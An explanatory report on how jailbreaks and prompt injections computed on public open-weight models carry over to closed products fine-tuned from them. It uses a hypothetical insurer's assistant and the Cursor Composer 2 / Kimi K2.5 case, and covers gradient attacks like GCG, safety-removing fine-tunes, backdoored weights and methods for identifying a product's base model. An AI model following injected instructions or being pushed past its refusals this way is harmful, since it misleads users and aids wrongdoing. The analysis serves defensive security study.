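# How attacks on open-weight AI models carry over to commercial products built on them

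## What is a closed product built on an open-weight model?

Many companies that sell AI services build them on a model that another developer has published. They download the model, train it further for a particular job, and sell access to the result while keeping their own version private. Customers can send text to the service and read its replies, but they cannot get the model itself. The original model is still available to everyone, including people who want to attack the service. In a transfer attack, the attacker finds an input that defeats the public model and then tries it on the private one.

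An invented company, Pellworth, will serve as the example. Pellworth sells insurers an assistant that reads claim letters and drafts replies. Training a large language model from scratch would cost far more than Pellworth has, which is the reason that Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, give for the whole practice. So Pellworth downloads a file of weights: the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that the model learned in training and that determine how it turns input into output. A model whose developer publishes the weights is an open-weight model, whether or not the training data and code come with it. The one Pellworth picks is its base model. (Engineers also use "base model" more narrowly, for a model before any chat or safety training. Pellworth's has had both.)

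### From download to product

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates a probability for every token that could come next in a text, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Training adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens in the training text become more probable. Safety training then adjusts the weights again to make a refusal the likely reply to a harmful request. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI trained its open-weight model gpt-oss to refuse both certain requests for harmful content and attempts to trick it into complying. The refusals depend on the same weights as the rest of the model's behavior, so anyone who changes the weights can change the refusals too, on purpose or by accident.

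Pellworth now fine-tunes the model, which means continuing its training on a smaller dataset, in this case several thousand of Pellworth's old claim letters, each with the reply a staff member wrote. Training starts from the downloaded weights and produces a derived model by adjusting them at each step so that the staff member's reply becomes a little more probable given the letter.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. A method that takes fewer computing resources is to freeze the downloaded weights and train a small set of added numbers, called an adapter. The best-known kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. For a large table of weights W, LoRA trains two thin tables, B and A, and the model uses W + BA in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while thin tables of width 8 hold 65,536 in total, or 0.4% as many. Training so few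 numbers does not guarantee a small change in behaviour. Developers can also freeze whole components. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied models that read images as well as text. In some of its test cases, only the language part had changed, so the part that processes images was still identical to the public one.

Pellworth runs the derived model on its own servers. It places a system prompt, a standing set of written instructions, before whatever the customer types. It may also add a guardrail layer, which is a check or restriction outside the model, such as a filter on inputs. The product is closed because customers use the service but never receive the weights.

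### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Two kinds of attack on Pellworth's assistant matter here, and they come from different people.

A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer a request its safety training should have made it refuse. The user types it. Someone with a Pellworth login might want help with a crime and have no interest in insurance.

In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material that the product reads. For example, a claimant hides a line in a letter telling the software to recommend payment. When the insurer's clerk loads the letter, the assistant follows the line as if it were an instruction from Pellworth. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, attributes this weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through a single channel. (NIST calls this case *indirect* prompt injection and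 uses "prompt injection" for a wider class that includes a user's own attempts to override the system prompt.) The victim is usually the user. The damage depends on what the product can do. If Pellworth lets the assistant send email or approve small claims, an injected line can trigger those actions as well as distort a draft.

An attacker can write either kind by hand or compute it, and the computed kind is where the public weights come in.

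### Who knows what

Tan and colleagues describe three parties: the base developer (which they call the "model distributor"), the product developer (the "victim") and the attacker.

The base developer trained the public model and knows everything about it, including the training data. It usually doesn't know that Pellworth exists. It can train the next release to resist attacks better, but it cannot change the copies people already have. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that a developer cannot recall open weights after releasing them.

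Pellworth, the product developer, has the base weights, its private letters and the derived weights. It decides how to fine-tune the model, what the system prompt contains, which filters to run and which customers to accept. It probably does not know what went into the base model's training, and it cannot tell whether someone is developing attacks on the base model.

The attacker has the full base model and can run any input through it, read its internal calculations and fine-tune copies of it. The attacker does not have Pellworth's letters, training settings or final weights. Tan and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows which base model the product came from, though companies do not always announce this.

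If a hundred companies fine-tune the same open-weight model, an attack input that still works after fine-tuning could threaten all of their products. Tan and colleagues add that it could also threaten products that nobody has deployed yet.

### What the attacker can see

White-box access means access to a model's weights and internal calculations. The most useful thing it gives an attacker is the gradient, which shows how a small change to the input would raise or lower the probability of a chosen answer. Black-box access means that the attacker can send inputs and see outputs, and nothing more. (NIST's strict definition of white-box knowledge includes the training data as well, which most open-weight releases leave out. NIST nonetheless describes open-weight models as offering ready white-box access, and that looser usage is the common one.)

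Pellworth's attacker fits neither description, because they have white-box access to the base model but no access to the product's weights. Researchers have not settled on a name for this. Wang and colleagues call it "grey-box", and their attacker may not query the finished product while making the attack. *Misrouter* (Fei, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the same term for an attacker who may send queries to the product. Tan and colleagues call it "no-box" access to the target with white-box access to its source, and their attacker gets no feedback from the product, not even a refusal.

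"No-box" also has an older, stricter meaning. *Adversarial Example Games* (2020) uses it for an attacker who knows only the general class of model that the target belongs to and has some data resembling its training data. An attacker who has the target's actual parent model has a large advantage over this one. Because the label covers both cases, a reader comparing results needs to check whether the attacker had the parent's weights and whether the attacker could test inputs on the target.

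A rule against test queries looks odd for a product that anyone can subscribe to, but it makes more sense for prompt injection, because the claimant posts one letter and never sees the insurer's screen. *SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, gives a similar example of an attacker without interactive access, who communicates one way through an indirect victim. It also notes that even attackers who can query may be limited by the number of requests allowed, their cost, or the wish to avoid suspicion.

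The rule against querying the product is unrealistically strict for a jailbreak by a paying user. A subscriber could compute a hundred candidate inputs on the base model, try each on Pellworth's assistant and keep whichever one works. Success rates from tests that forbid queries therefore probably understate what a subscriber could achieve, other things being equal.

### Sending an input, editing a copy, tampering with the source

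An attacker who has the base weights can use them to search for an input that makes the model give an answer it should refuse to give. The attacker picks the answer, measures how probable it is, uses the gradient to choose a change to the input that makes it more probable, and repeats this many times. The best-known method of this type for text is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG produces text, and similar methods produce images for models that read them. Anyone can send the text to any product that accepts text, but it may not work there.

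The search has two advantages over trial and error on the product itself. White-box methods can outperform the best black-box ones, according to the studies that *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) reviews. The search also runs on the attacker's own machine, so nothing appears in Pellworth's logs until the attacker submits the finished input.

The attacker can also edit the weights. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can remove much of a model's safety training. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) ranks this as the most invasive white-box jailbreak, with deeper and longer-lasting effects than any prompt-based attack. Filters do not help, because anyone running their own copy can leave them out, as *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes about open-weight models in general. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, lists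 more than 8,000 under the search term "abliterated", a word for models from which someone has removed the refusals, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

All of that changes only the attacker's copy. Pellworth's weights stay the same, so its assistant still refuses the same requests. An edited copy may itself be dangerous, but the attacker can send Pellworth's assistant only inputs, not the edited weights.

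Much of the public argument about open-weight models concerns edited copies, so its evidence does not settle whether attacks transfer to products. For example, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company fine-tuned gpt-oss before release, as an attacker might, and checked whether the result reached the company's threshold for high capability in biology and chemistry or in cyber attacks. This is a sensible test of what a malicious person could do with a private copy, but Pellworth could not use it to judge whether an input computed on gpt-oss will defeat a product made from it.

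Fei and colleagues faced the same boundary when designing attacks. They study mixture-of-experts models, in which a small routing component sends each token through only some of the model's sub-networks. Earlier attacks altered the routing directly, so they worked only on copies that the attacker ran. To attack hosted services, Fei and colleagues had to look for inputs that would push the routing in a similar direction, which is harder because an input influences the routing but doesn't control it.

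Editing the base model's weights can still help an attacker search for inputs that work on the product. Tan and colleagues allow their attacker to fine-tune copies of the base on unrelated data and use them as stand-ins for the product. Wang and colleagues add random changes to the base's weights while they compute an image, so that the image does not depend too closely on one exact set of weights. In both cases, the attacker gives the product only an input.

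Someone could also tamper with the model before Pellworth downloads it. *Can Open Be Too Open?* describes an attacker who alters published weights and redistributes them under the original name on a site that looks genuine. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a variant in which the attacker uploads a doctored adapter to a sharing platform for others to merge into their models. Here the change to the weights does reach the product, because Pellworth installs it. It might be a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger. NIST cites research in which backdoors survived later fine-tuning. But this attacker has to get into Pellworth's supply chain before the download. A transfer attack doesn't require that access, so Pellworth could still face one years after downloading and verifying the genuine file.

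### Counting successes

To measure an attack, researchers create a batch of inputs, run them on a model and have a judge, usually another model, mark each reply as harmful or not. The attack success rate is the share of inputs that succeed on a given model. Tan and colleagues define the transfer success rate as the share of all inputs that succeed on both the model used to compute them and the target model.

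Suppose an attacker computes 100 inputs on Pellworth's base model and then tries all of them on Pellworth's assistant.

| | Succeeds on the product | Fails on the product | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Succeeds on the base** | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| **Fails on the base** | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The attack success rate is 80% on the base and 50% on the product. The transfer success rate is 45%, because 5 of the inputs that worked on the product had failed on the base. A researcher might instead divide by the 80 inputs that worked on the base, which gives 45 out of 80, or 56%.

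People loosely use "transfer" for all of these figures. Wang and colleagues count success on the target alone. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tests transfer only on tasks where the attack had already had some success on the source model, which tends to give a higher number than counting every attempt. Studies also judge success differently. Tan and colleagues use a language model to decide whether a reply is harmful, while Wang and colleagues mainly check that the reply contains a set phrase of agreement and no refusal wording. A reply can pass that check without containing anything useful to a criminal.

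None of these rates shows how the product would have responded without an attack. Fine-tuning can weaken safety training even when the developer doesn't intend it to. Fei and colleagues gave six fine-tuned models harmful requests with no attack added, and got harmful answers to between 0% and 32% of them, depending on the model. If Pellworth's assistant were like the worst of those models, many of the 50 successes in the table might have happened without an attack.

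## Which products depend on open-weight models, and can outsiders tell?

Pellworth's attacker starts with knowledge of the right base model. A real attacker has this advantage only if the product was built on an open-weight model and the attacker can find out which one. The best-documented case is Composer 2, a coding model.

### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Cursor sells a code editor with built-in AI models. On 19 March 2026 it launched Composer 2, its own model for writing and editing code. In the launch post, Cursor called the model "frontier-level" and gave prices and test scores, but did not name the model it had started from, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*.

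A developer who posts as Fynn found out within hours. VentureBeat reports that Fynn intercepted the editor's traffic on a local machine and read the model's name in an outgoing request. The name contained "kimi-k2p5-rl". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and RL stands for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Fynn did not have to analyse any of the model's answers. Cursor's previous model had blocked this kind of interception, and Cursor quickly blocked it again. (The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) credits the discovery to Moonshot's own employees instead.)

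Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, confirmed the connection within hours, and co-founder Aman Sanger said leaving it out of the launch post was a mistake. Moonshot then congratulated Cursor in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces. The post described an "authorized commercial partnership" in which Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for others.

Cursor now says in its own documents that it built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush calls Kimi K2.5 an open base model and thanks the team behind it. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says the company chose it after comparing candidates on how well they predicted Cursor's own code, what they knew about coding, how well they kept track of changing information, and how efficiently they ran. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for any one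 token. Cursor trained it further on a large collection of text, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks that imitated real sessions in the editor.

Robinson said that about a quarter of the computing that went into Composer 2 came from the Kimi base and the rest from Cursor's own training. (The Decoder reports a quarter of the *pretraining*, which is a different quantity.) Either way, Cursor did far more than the light fine-tuning in the Pellworth example. But the figure measures computing, and a long training run can change the weights a little or a lot, so it doesn't show that three quarters of the model is new. According to the technical report, each step of reinforcement learning changed the model's trillion weights so little that Cursor could compress the difference to a few gigabytes, though many small steps can add up to a large change.

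The test scores are mixed too. On Cursor's own benchmark, Kimi K2.5 scores 36.0 and Composer 2 scores 61.3. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing software bugs, Composer 2 scores 73.7. Cursor measured 65.1 for Kimi K2.5 on the same test, while Moonshot reports 73.0. The technical report describes the two models' performance as similar. These scores measure only coding, so they don't show whether the two models refuse the same requests or can be fooled by the same inputs.

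In May 2026 Cursor released a successor, Composer 2.5, and named its base at launch. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, it starts from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint (a saved version of the weights). The newsletter handyai (2026), in *Model Drop*, puts Cursor's share of the total computing at 85% this time. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the additional training data as undisclosed. An attacker who had spent March studying Kimi K2.5 could have tried the results on both products. This overlap may not last, because Cursor is also training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, and that model would have no public base.

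### What each company in the chain doesn't know

In this case, Moonshot trained the base model, Fireworks hosted it, and Cursor fine-tuned it and built the application that programmers used. For other products, one company might fine-tune a model and sell it to a second company, which puts it into an app.

Some information is lost each time a model passes from one company to another. Most base developers do not release their training data. A host knows which companies use the model through its service, but the base developer may not. If The Decoder is right that Moonshot employees had to investigate Composer 2, some of Moonshot's staff did not know about a use that their company described as authorised. A host may also run a compressed copy, with the weights rounded to save memory, under the same model name. An application developer who selects a model by name might not notice.

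A fine-tuner can rename the derived model, and an application developer who buys it may never learn the original name. The developer also rarely sees the fine-tuning data, so it can't judge whether the training weakened the model's refusals. The application's customers get only a product name. US disclosure laws generally require a company to tell people they are talking to an AI, but none requires it to name the model's maker, according to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*.

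### Parts other than the main model

Pellworth could train its own language model from scratch and still depend on open weights, because a product usually contains several models.

If claimants send photographs, the assistant needs an image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers that the language model can process. If the assistant looks up policy clauses, it probably uses a text-embedding model, which turns passages with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers so that the software can find the clauses closest in meaning to a claim letter. The filters in Pellworth's guardrail layer may also be models. Developers can download open-weight models for all three jobs.

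Pellworth has less reason to fine-tune these parts than to fine-tune the model that writes its letters, so it may well run them exactly as downloaded. The attacker would then have white-box access to the exact part in use, which is better than having access to a similar one. The attacker could look for an image that the encoder misreads (a later section covers attacks on shared encoders), a passage that the search returns for far too many letters, or a request that the filter wrongly passes.

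Naming a product's main model does not reveal the other models it uses. For example, the *Composer 2 Technical Report* lists semantic search, or search by meaning, among the tools that Composer 2 can use. Such searches normally rely on an embedding model, and knowing that Composer 2 came from Kimi K2.5 does not tell an outsider which embedding model that is.

### How common is this?

The derived models most relevant to this report are the hardest to count, because companies don't publish the ones they use in closed products. Hugging Face's totals include only the derived models that people have uploaded.

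The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, estimated in March 2026 that about 80% of American AI startups use Chinese open models, according to 观察者网's *又一美国科技巨头，悄然转向中国大模型* (2026), a Chinese news article. The article also reports that Chinese models' share of the text passing through OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, rose from under 2% to over 40% in a year, and that people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times by January 2026. These figures suggest heavy use, but they don't measure how many products depend on the models. The startup estimate may include companies that only tried a model briefly, and one engineer can download a model many times.

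Large companies seem to be further behind. Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, found in August that open-weight models were still far from the norm in business AI, although they were more popular in highly regulated industries. They may soon become more common, since nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more of them over the next year, according to a Capgemini survey cited in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*

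The main attraction of open-weight models is their lower cost. Straight Arrow News reports that Chinese open-weight models cost 60–90% less than American alternatives. Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, saw its gross margin fall from about 50% to minus 50% by June 2026 because of the price of AI models. According to *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026), the margin turned positive after Harvey built a model on Moonshot's Kimi K3.

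Harvey and Cursor sell products that run on derived models. News reports often list them alongside companies that may simply run an open model as downloaded, and the two situations carry different risks. An attacker who targets an unchanged model can work on the exact weights and has to worry only about the system prompt, the guardrail layer and any compression. Against a derived model, the attacker also has to hope that the input survives the fine-tuning. Published reports often don't make clear which kind a company has:

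| Company | Open-weight models in use | Who uses them | Derived model? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Kimi K2.5 | Customers | Yes | Cursor |
| Harvey | Kimi K3 | Customers | Yes | Constantin |
| Airbnb | Qwen | Customer service | Not stated | 观察者网 |
| SAP | Lower-cost models, not named | Users of some SAP products, including an internal consulting assistant | Not stated | Cybernews |
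| Coinbase | GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.7 | Its own engineers | Not stated | 观察者网 |
| Revolut | Chinese models, not named | 2,000 of its engineers | Not stated | Cybernews |
| Uber | Chinese models, not named | Not stated | Not stated | Straight Arrow News |

Coinbase and Revolut are weak examples of closed products because the reports describe employees using the models for their own work, so an outsider can't log in and attempt a jailbreak. Prompt injection remains possible if the engineers' tools read code or documents from outside the company. Airbnb is closer to the Pellworth case, since members of the public write to its customer service, but Airbnb says its use of Chinese open-weight models is limited and goes through approved American vendors.

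Some companies also use several models at once. Coinbase, for example, cut its AI spending by almost half, partly by sending different tasks to different models. An attacker may know every model such a company uses but not which one will process a particular input.

### Identifying a base from its outputs

Fynn relied on a leak. Without one, an outsider can compare the product's answers with those of public models, because fine-tuning usually preserves many of the base model's response patterns.

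Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, turned this idea into a statistical test. The tester writes a large number of short, random text openings and avoids any with an obvious continuation, since almost every model would finish "To be or not to" in the same way. The tester then gives each opening to the product and to the suspected base and records the first token that each produces. Their similarity, μ, is the share of openings on which the two tokens match:

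μ = matching first tokens ÷ number of openings

No fixed level of agreement (μ) proves descent, because unrelated models often agree too. The tester therefore also measures how often the product agrees with control models, which are public models that could not be its parent. The suspected base must agree with the product more often than every control does, by more than chance would explain. The test sets a stricter threshold when there are more controls, because more comparisons make a fluke more likely.

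Suppose Pellworth's assistant matches the suspected base on 46% of 3,000 openings and matches the closest control on 41%. If the assistant were no closer to the suspected base than to that control, a gap this large would turn up less than once in 10,000 tries. With only 100 openings, the same gap would turn up about one time in four, so the tester would learn very little.

Nikolić and colleagues tried the method on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, in two collections. With 3,000 openings per model, the test was right 90–95% of the time when it named a parent (its precision). It found the parents of 89% of derived models in the collection of larger models and 82% in the collection of smaller ones (its recall), so it missed about one in nine in the first and nearly one in five in the second.

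Using more openings finds more parents but also produces more false alarms. On the smaller models, going from 500 openings to 2,000 raised recall from 56% to 77% and lowered precision from 95% to 92%, because the larger sample also picked up weak resemblances between models that were not parent and child. Of these 531 models, 383 were derived from another model. Precision would probably be lower still in a population where few models had a public parent.

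The choice of controls matters even more. With just four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55% on the larger models and below 10% on the smaller ones. The test does better when the tester already has one particular parent in mind, as someone checking a rumour about Pellworth would. In that case, precision came close to 100%, with recall about the same.

These results may not carry over to a product like Composer 2. The largest models in the study had 4 billion weights, and Kimi K2.5 has 260 times as many. Nikolić and colleagues warn that heavy retraining, which Cursor did, can erase the resemblance. The test also relies on the product continuing whatever text it receives, but Pellworth's assistant has a system prompt and might start every reply with "Dear". Outsiders sometimes can't reach the model directly. When Cursor released the first Composer model, Willison (2025) found no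 way to call it except through the editor.

*Stemma* (2026), a newer method, counts two models as related even when their owners have set them up differently. It needs only ordinary text replies from the suspect product, but it needs more from the base model, namely the scores it gives to every possible next token. It also assumes that the product's owner does not detect or alter the test questions. Nikolić and colleagues likewise leave out companies that try to disguise a model's origin, so the published error rates apply only to products whose owners aren't trying to hide which model they use.

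Model equality testing checks whether a service's replies follow the same pattern as those of a reference copy. It can catch a host that has swapped or compressed a model, and it can help to confirm that a product runs an open model unchanged. It can't identify which model a product was fine-tuned from, because a fine-tuned version and an unrelated model would both test as different from the reference copy. An independence test can look for signs of a shared origin in two models' weights, but it needs both sets of weights, and an outsider studying a closed product doesn't have that product's weights.

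| Test | What it can establish | What the tester needs from the base | What the tester needs from the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues | Whether the product came from this base | Replies, plus replies from control models | First token of each reply |
| *Stemma* | Whether the two are related | Scores for every possible next token | Text replies |
| Model equality test | Whether the product runs this exact model | Replies from a reference copy | Text replies |
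| Independence test on weights | Whether the two models share an ancestor | Weights | Weights |

### How much does secrecy protect?

Researchers designed these tests mainly for base developers who want to enforce their licences. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) assumes that the tester owns the base, and so has full access to it, but may have only limited access to the suspect product. When the base is an open-weight model, everyone has full access to it, including Pellworth's attacker.

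A paying subscriber may not bother to test which model a product uses, because few open-weight models are good enough to build a commercial product on. The same names (Kimi, GLM, Qwen, DeepSeek) recur in the reports above. A subscriber who suspects five models can compute attack inputs on all five and try them all on the product. This takes about five times as much computing as using one model, which is only an inconvenience.

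Secrecy hinders the claimant more, because the claimant can't run tests on Pellworth's assistant and has to guess its base model. If the guess is wrong, the attack has to carry over between unrelated models, which is less reliable. This protection ends permanently once someone else publicly identifies the base model, which took a few hours with Cursor's Composer 2.

The secrecy also harms Pellworth's customers. If a researcher publishes an attack on the base model, an insurer that doesn't know the assistant is built on that model has no reason to ask whether the assistant is affected. An attacker who has identified the base model can start testing the attack on the assistant the same day.

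## Why can an attack computed on the base model work on the product?

An input that defeats Pellworth's base model will also work on its assistant if fine-tuning preserves enough of the base model's behaviour. Simple arithmetic explains much of why this can happen, and experiments on real models help explain the rest.

### What the weights add

Suppose a subscriber types a harmful request into Pellworth's assistant and gets a refusal, then rewords it and gets the same refusal. The second wording may have come much closer to working, but the identical replies don't show this, so the subscriber can't tell how to change the request next.

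An attacker with a copy of the base model can read the probabilities behind each refusal and see how close the attempt came to succeeding. One wording may have given a compliant answer a one-in-a-million chance, while another gave it a one-in-a-thousand chance. Although both attempts failed, the attacker can tell that the second is a better starting point.

An attacker uses the gradient to decide what to change in the input. With access to the weights, the attacker can compute it by working backwards through the model's calculations once, which gives the effect of changing each part of the input. Someone without the weights could estimate those effects by altering one part at a time, but that takes a separate trial for every part. The gradient is less precise for text because words can't be changed by small amounts. The attacker therefore uses it only to pick promising replacement tokens,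 then runs them through the model to find out which ones help.

The attacker can also read the model's internal states. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called a representation, for each token. Llama-2-7B, a Meta model used in many of these experiments, has 32 layers, and each list contains 4,096 numbers. Inputs that the model responds to similarly tend to have similar representations, so an attacker can look for what the representations of successful attacks have in common.

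An attacker can run as many trials as they like on a private copy of the model. Tan and colleagues needed about ten minutes per input to run GCG on Llama-2-7B, so a hundred inputs would take about 17 hours. They also fine-tuned a copy of a model that size to stand in for the product, which took about 45 minutes on eight high-end Nvidia processors.

The attacker needs the weights only for this preparation. Getting the finished input to Pellworth's assistant takes a login or a postage stamp.

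### A model with three weights

Imagine a model that reads three numbers, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. If the total is positive, it refuses. The base model's weights are w = (2, −1, 1), and a harmful request is x = (1, 0, 1). Its score is

w·x = (2 × 1) + (−1 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 3

so the base refuses. In a model this simple, the gradient is just w. Raising the first or third number raises the score, and raising the second lowers it. The attacker therefore moves each number by 1 in whichever direction lowers the score, which gives x′ = (0, 1, 0). The score falls by 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, to −1, and the base answers.

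The attacker now tries x′ on a fine-tuned version of the base and on a model with no connection to it:

| Model | Weights | Score of x | Score of x′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (2, −1, 1) | 3 (refuses) | −1 (answers) |
| Fine-tuned from the base | (1.7, −0.8, 1.1) | 2.8 (refuses) | −0.8 (answers) |
| Unrelated | (1, 2, −0.5) | 0.5 (refuses) | 2 (refuses) |

Fine-tuning changed all three weights but none of their signs, so each of the attacker's moves still lowers the score, by a total of 3.6 instead of 4. In the unrelated model, the second and third weights have the opposite signs, so two of the three moves make a refusal more likely.

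This works for any weights. Write Δ for the change that fine-tuning makes, so that the product's weights are w + Δ. Then

(w + Δ)·x′ = w·x′ + Δ·x′

The product's score is the base model's score plus a term from the weight change. Here Δ = (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), so the extra term is 0.2 and the product's score is −1 + 0.2 = −0.8. The attack would have failed only if the extra term had been larger than 1.

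An attack that succeeds on the base model by a wide margin can therefore survive more fine-tuning. Suppose the attacker had stopped at the first input that worked on the base model, (0, 1, 0.9). The base model scores it at −0.1 and answers, but the product scores it at 0.19 and refuses.

Whether a weight change blocks the attack depends on its direction as well as its size. Adding 5 to the base's first weight doesn't change x′'s score, because x′ has a zero in that position. Adding only 1.5 to the second weight blocks the attack, because x′ then scores 0.5, while the original request still scores 3. Pellworth fine-tunes on claim letters and isn't trying to block any particular attack, so it would block this one only by luck.

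When the input is long, fine-tuning is unlikely to undo an attack by accident. For example, a model might read 10,000 numbers, multiply each by a weight of either 1 or −1, and add the results to get a score. If the attacker moves each number by 0.01 against the sign of its weight, the score falls by 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. If fine-tuning then randomly raises or lowers every weight by 0.15, the effects on the attack mostly cancel out, typically leaving a difference of about 0.01 × 0.15 × √10,000 = 0.15. The score still falls by about 100. In an unrelated model with its own random signs, the same changes to the input would typically move the score by about 1, up or down. Real fine-tuning isn't random, but it would have to be far from random to undo an attack like this by accident.

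### Where the analogy ends

Unlike a single multiplication and sum, a large network has many layers, each of which transforms the previous layer's output nonlinearly, so doubling an input does not double the result. The product's response is still the base model's response plus a difference, but multiplying Δ by the input no longer gives that difference. A small change in an early layer can grow or disappear as it passes through later ones. The only way to find out how fine-tuning affected a particular attack is to run the attack on the product.

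The toy model also has a single score and a single decision, whereas a real reply consists of many tokens, and a model can open with agreement and then refuse or write something useless.

However, its decision rule resembles the way some real models refuse requests. According to *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025), Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal in several open-weight models depends on a single direction in the internal states. Pushing the internal state along that direction made a model refuse even harmless requests. Refusal in these models is therefore similar to a score of the form w·x, where x is the internal state instead of the input.

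The toy example also shows why it helps the attacker that the finished attack is an ordinary input. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compares attacks on inputs with attacks on internal states, and proves that they transfer differently between two simple networks that always give the same output but represent the input differently inside. For example, a twin of the base could store its three numbers in the order third, first, second, with its weights reordered to match, (1, 2, −1). The twin would score x at 3 and x′ at −1, exactly as the base does, so the attack would work on both. But if the attacker added the same three steps, (−1, 1, −1), directly to the stored numbers in each model, the base's score would fall by 4 while the twin's would rise by 2, because the steps would be added to the wrong numbers. The same pattern appeared in real language models, where jailbreaks that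 edited the internal states worked on the model under attack and failed on others.

Pellworth's attacker can't edit the assistant's internal states, but the distinction matters for images. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, which develops the same argument, points out that text enters a model as tokens from a fixed list, while an image enters through a component called a projector, which differs from model to model. An image attack therefore behaves more like an edit to internal states, and it carries over only if the two models' internal layouts match. There is no reason to expect that of separately trained models. A product, however, starts with its base's image encoder and projector. If the developer freezes both, an attack image produces exactly the same numbers in the product as in the base, at least until those numbers reach the language part of the model.

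### Inheritance in image models

Researchers first saw this inheritance in image classifiers. According to Tan and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues first showed in 2020 that attack images computed on a base model fool its fine-tuned versions more often than images computed on other models do. In *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), Ban and Dong targeted the base model's early layers because those layers change little during fine-tuning.

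*Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) extended Ban and Dong's setting. The attacker has the public image model, knows as little about the fine-tuning as Pellworth's attacker does, and may change each picture only within a fixed limit. A picture contains a great many numbers, so the arithmetic of the 10,000 small steps applies fairly directly.

The early-layer explanation doesn't seem to fit language models. When Tan and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B's chat version with five fine-tuned copies, they found no layers that were clearly more stable than the others. They also adapted Ban and Dong's method to text, but the resulting attacks transferred poorly. If fine-tuned language models inherit weaknesses, the cause is probably more general than a few untouched layers.

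### Can the base's internal states predict transfer?

Tan and colleagues looked for the reason in the base model's internal representations. They wanted to know whether these representations alone could be used to identify which attack inputs would also work on a fine-tuned model the attacker had never examined.

The researchers used GCG to compute an attack input on the base model for each of 400 harmful requests. They ran these inputs through the base model and saved its internal states at every layer. They also fine-tuned five copies of the model, two on general instructions, two on programming and one on school mathematics. For each copy, they recorded which inputs worked on both it and the base model.

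Then they trained linear probes on the saved states. A linear probe is the three-weight model again, with thousands of weights. It takes the internal state h at one layer, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and makes its prediction from the sign:

v·h + b > 0 means "this input will carry over"

Training finds the v and b that best separate the inputs that carried over from those that didn't. The probes were trained on four of the fine-tuned copies and tested on the fifth.

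For Llama-2-7B, the predictions were correct about 75% of the time or more from roughly the fifteenth layer onward, and less often in earlier layers. They were about as accurate when the fifth copy was the mathematics model, even though none of the other four had been trained on mathematics. Accuracy rose with depth in the same way for other base models.

How impressive 75% accuracy is depends on what share of the inputs carried over. If half did, guessing would be right half the time. But in Tan and colleagues' main tests, only about a quarter of GCG's inputs carried over from Llama-2-7B, and with that mix a probe could reach 75% by always predicting failure. They probably balanced the inputs that carried over against those that didn't, because they describe balancing the groups in a companion experiment, where the probe separates inputs that beat the base model from inputs that don't. Before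 using a layer in their own attack, they also ran a permutation test on it, which compares the probe with others trained on shuffled labels. The internal states therefore very likely contain some information about transfer.

It is harder to judge how much, because the inputs may not have been new to the probes, even though the fifth copy was. A linear probe that reads 4,096 numbers per input can memorise the labels of 400 inputs, and memorised labels would predict the fifth copy quite well if mostly the same inputs fail on all five copies. Memorising should work about equally well at any layer, though, so the improvement with depth suggests that it doesn't explain the whole score. The labels also count an input that fails on the base model as one that didn't carry over. Unless Tan and colleagues removed those inputs first, part of the probes' score came from detecting attacks that had failed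 even on the base model.

### Prediction and cause

Even a perfect probe would show only that something in the internal states correlates with transfer. The probe might be detecting how decisively an input succeeded against the base model. In the toy model, that would predict transfer well even if no special feature made inputs transferable. To learn what causes transfer, researchers have to change the internal states and see whether transfer changes.

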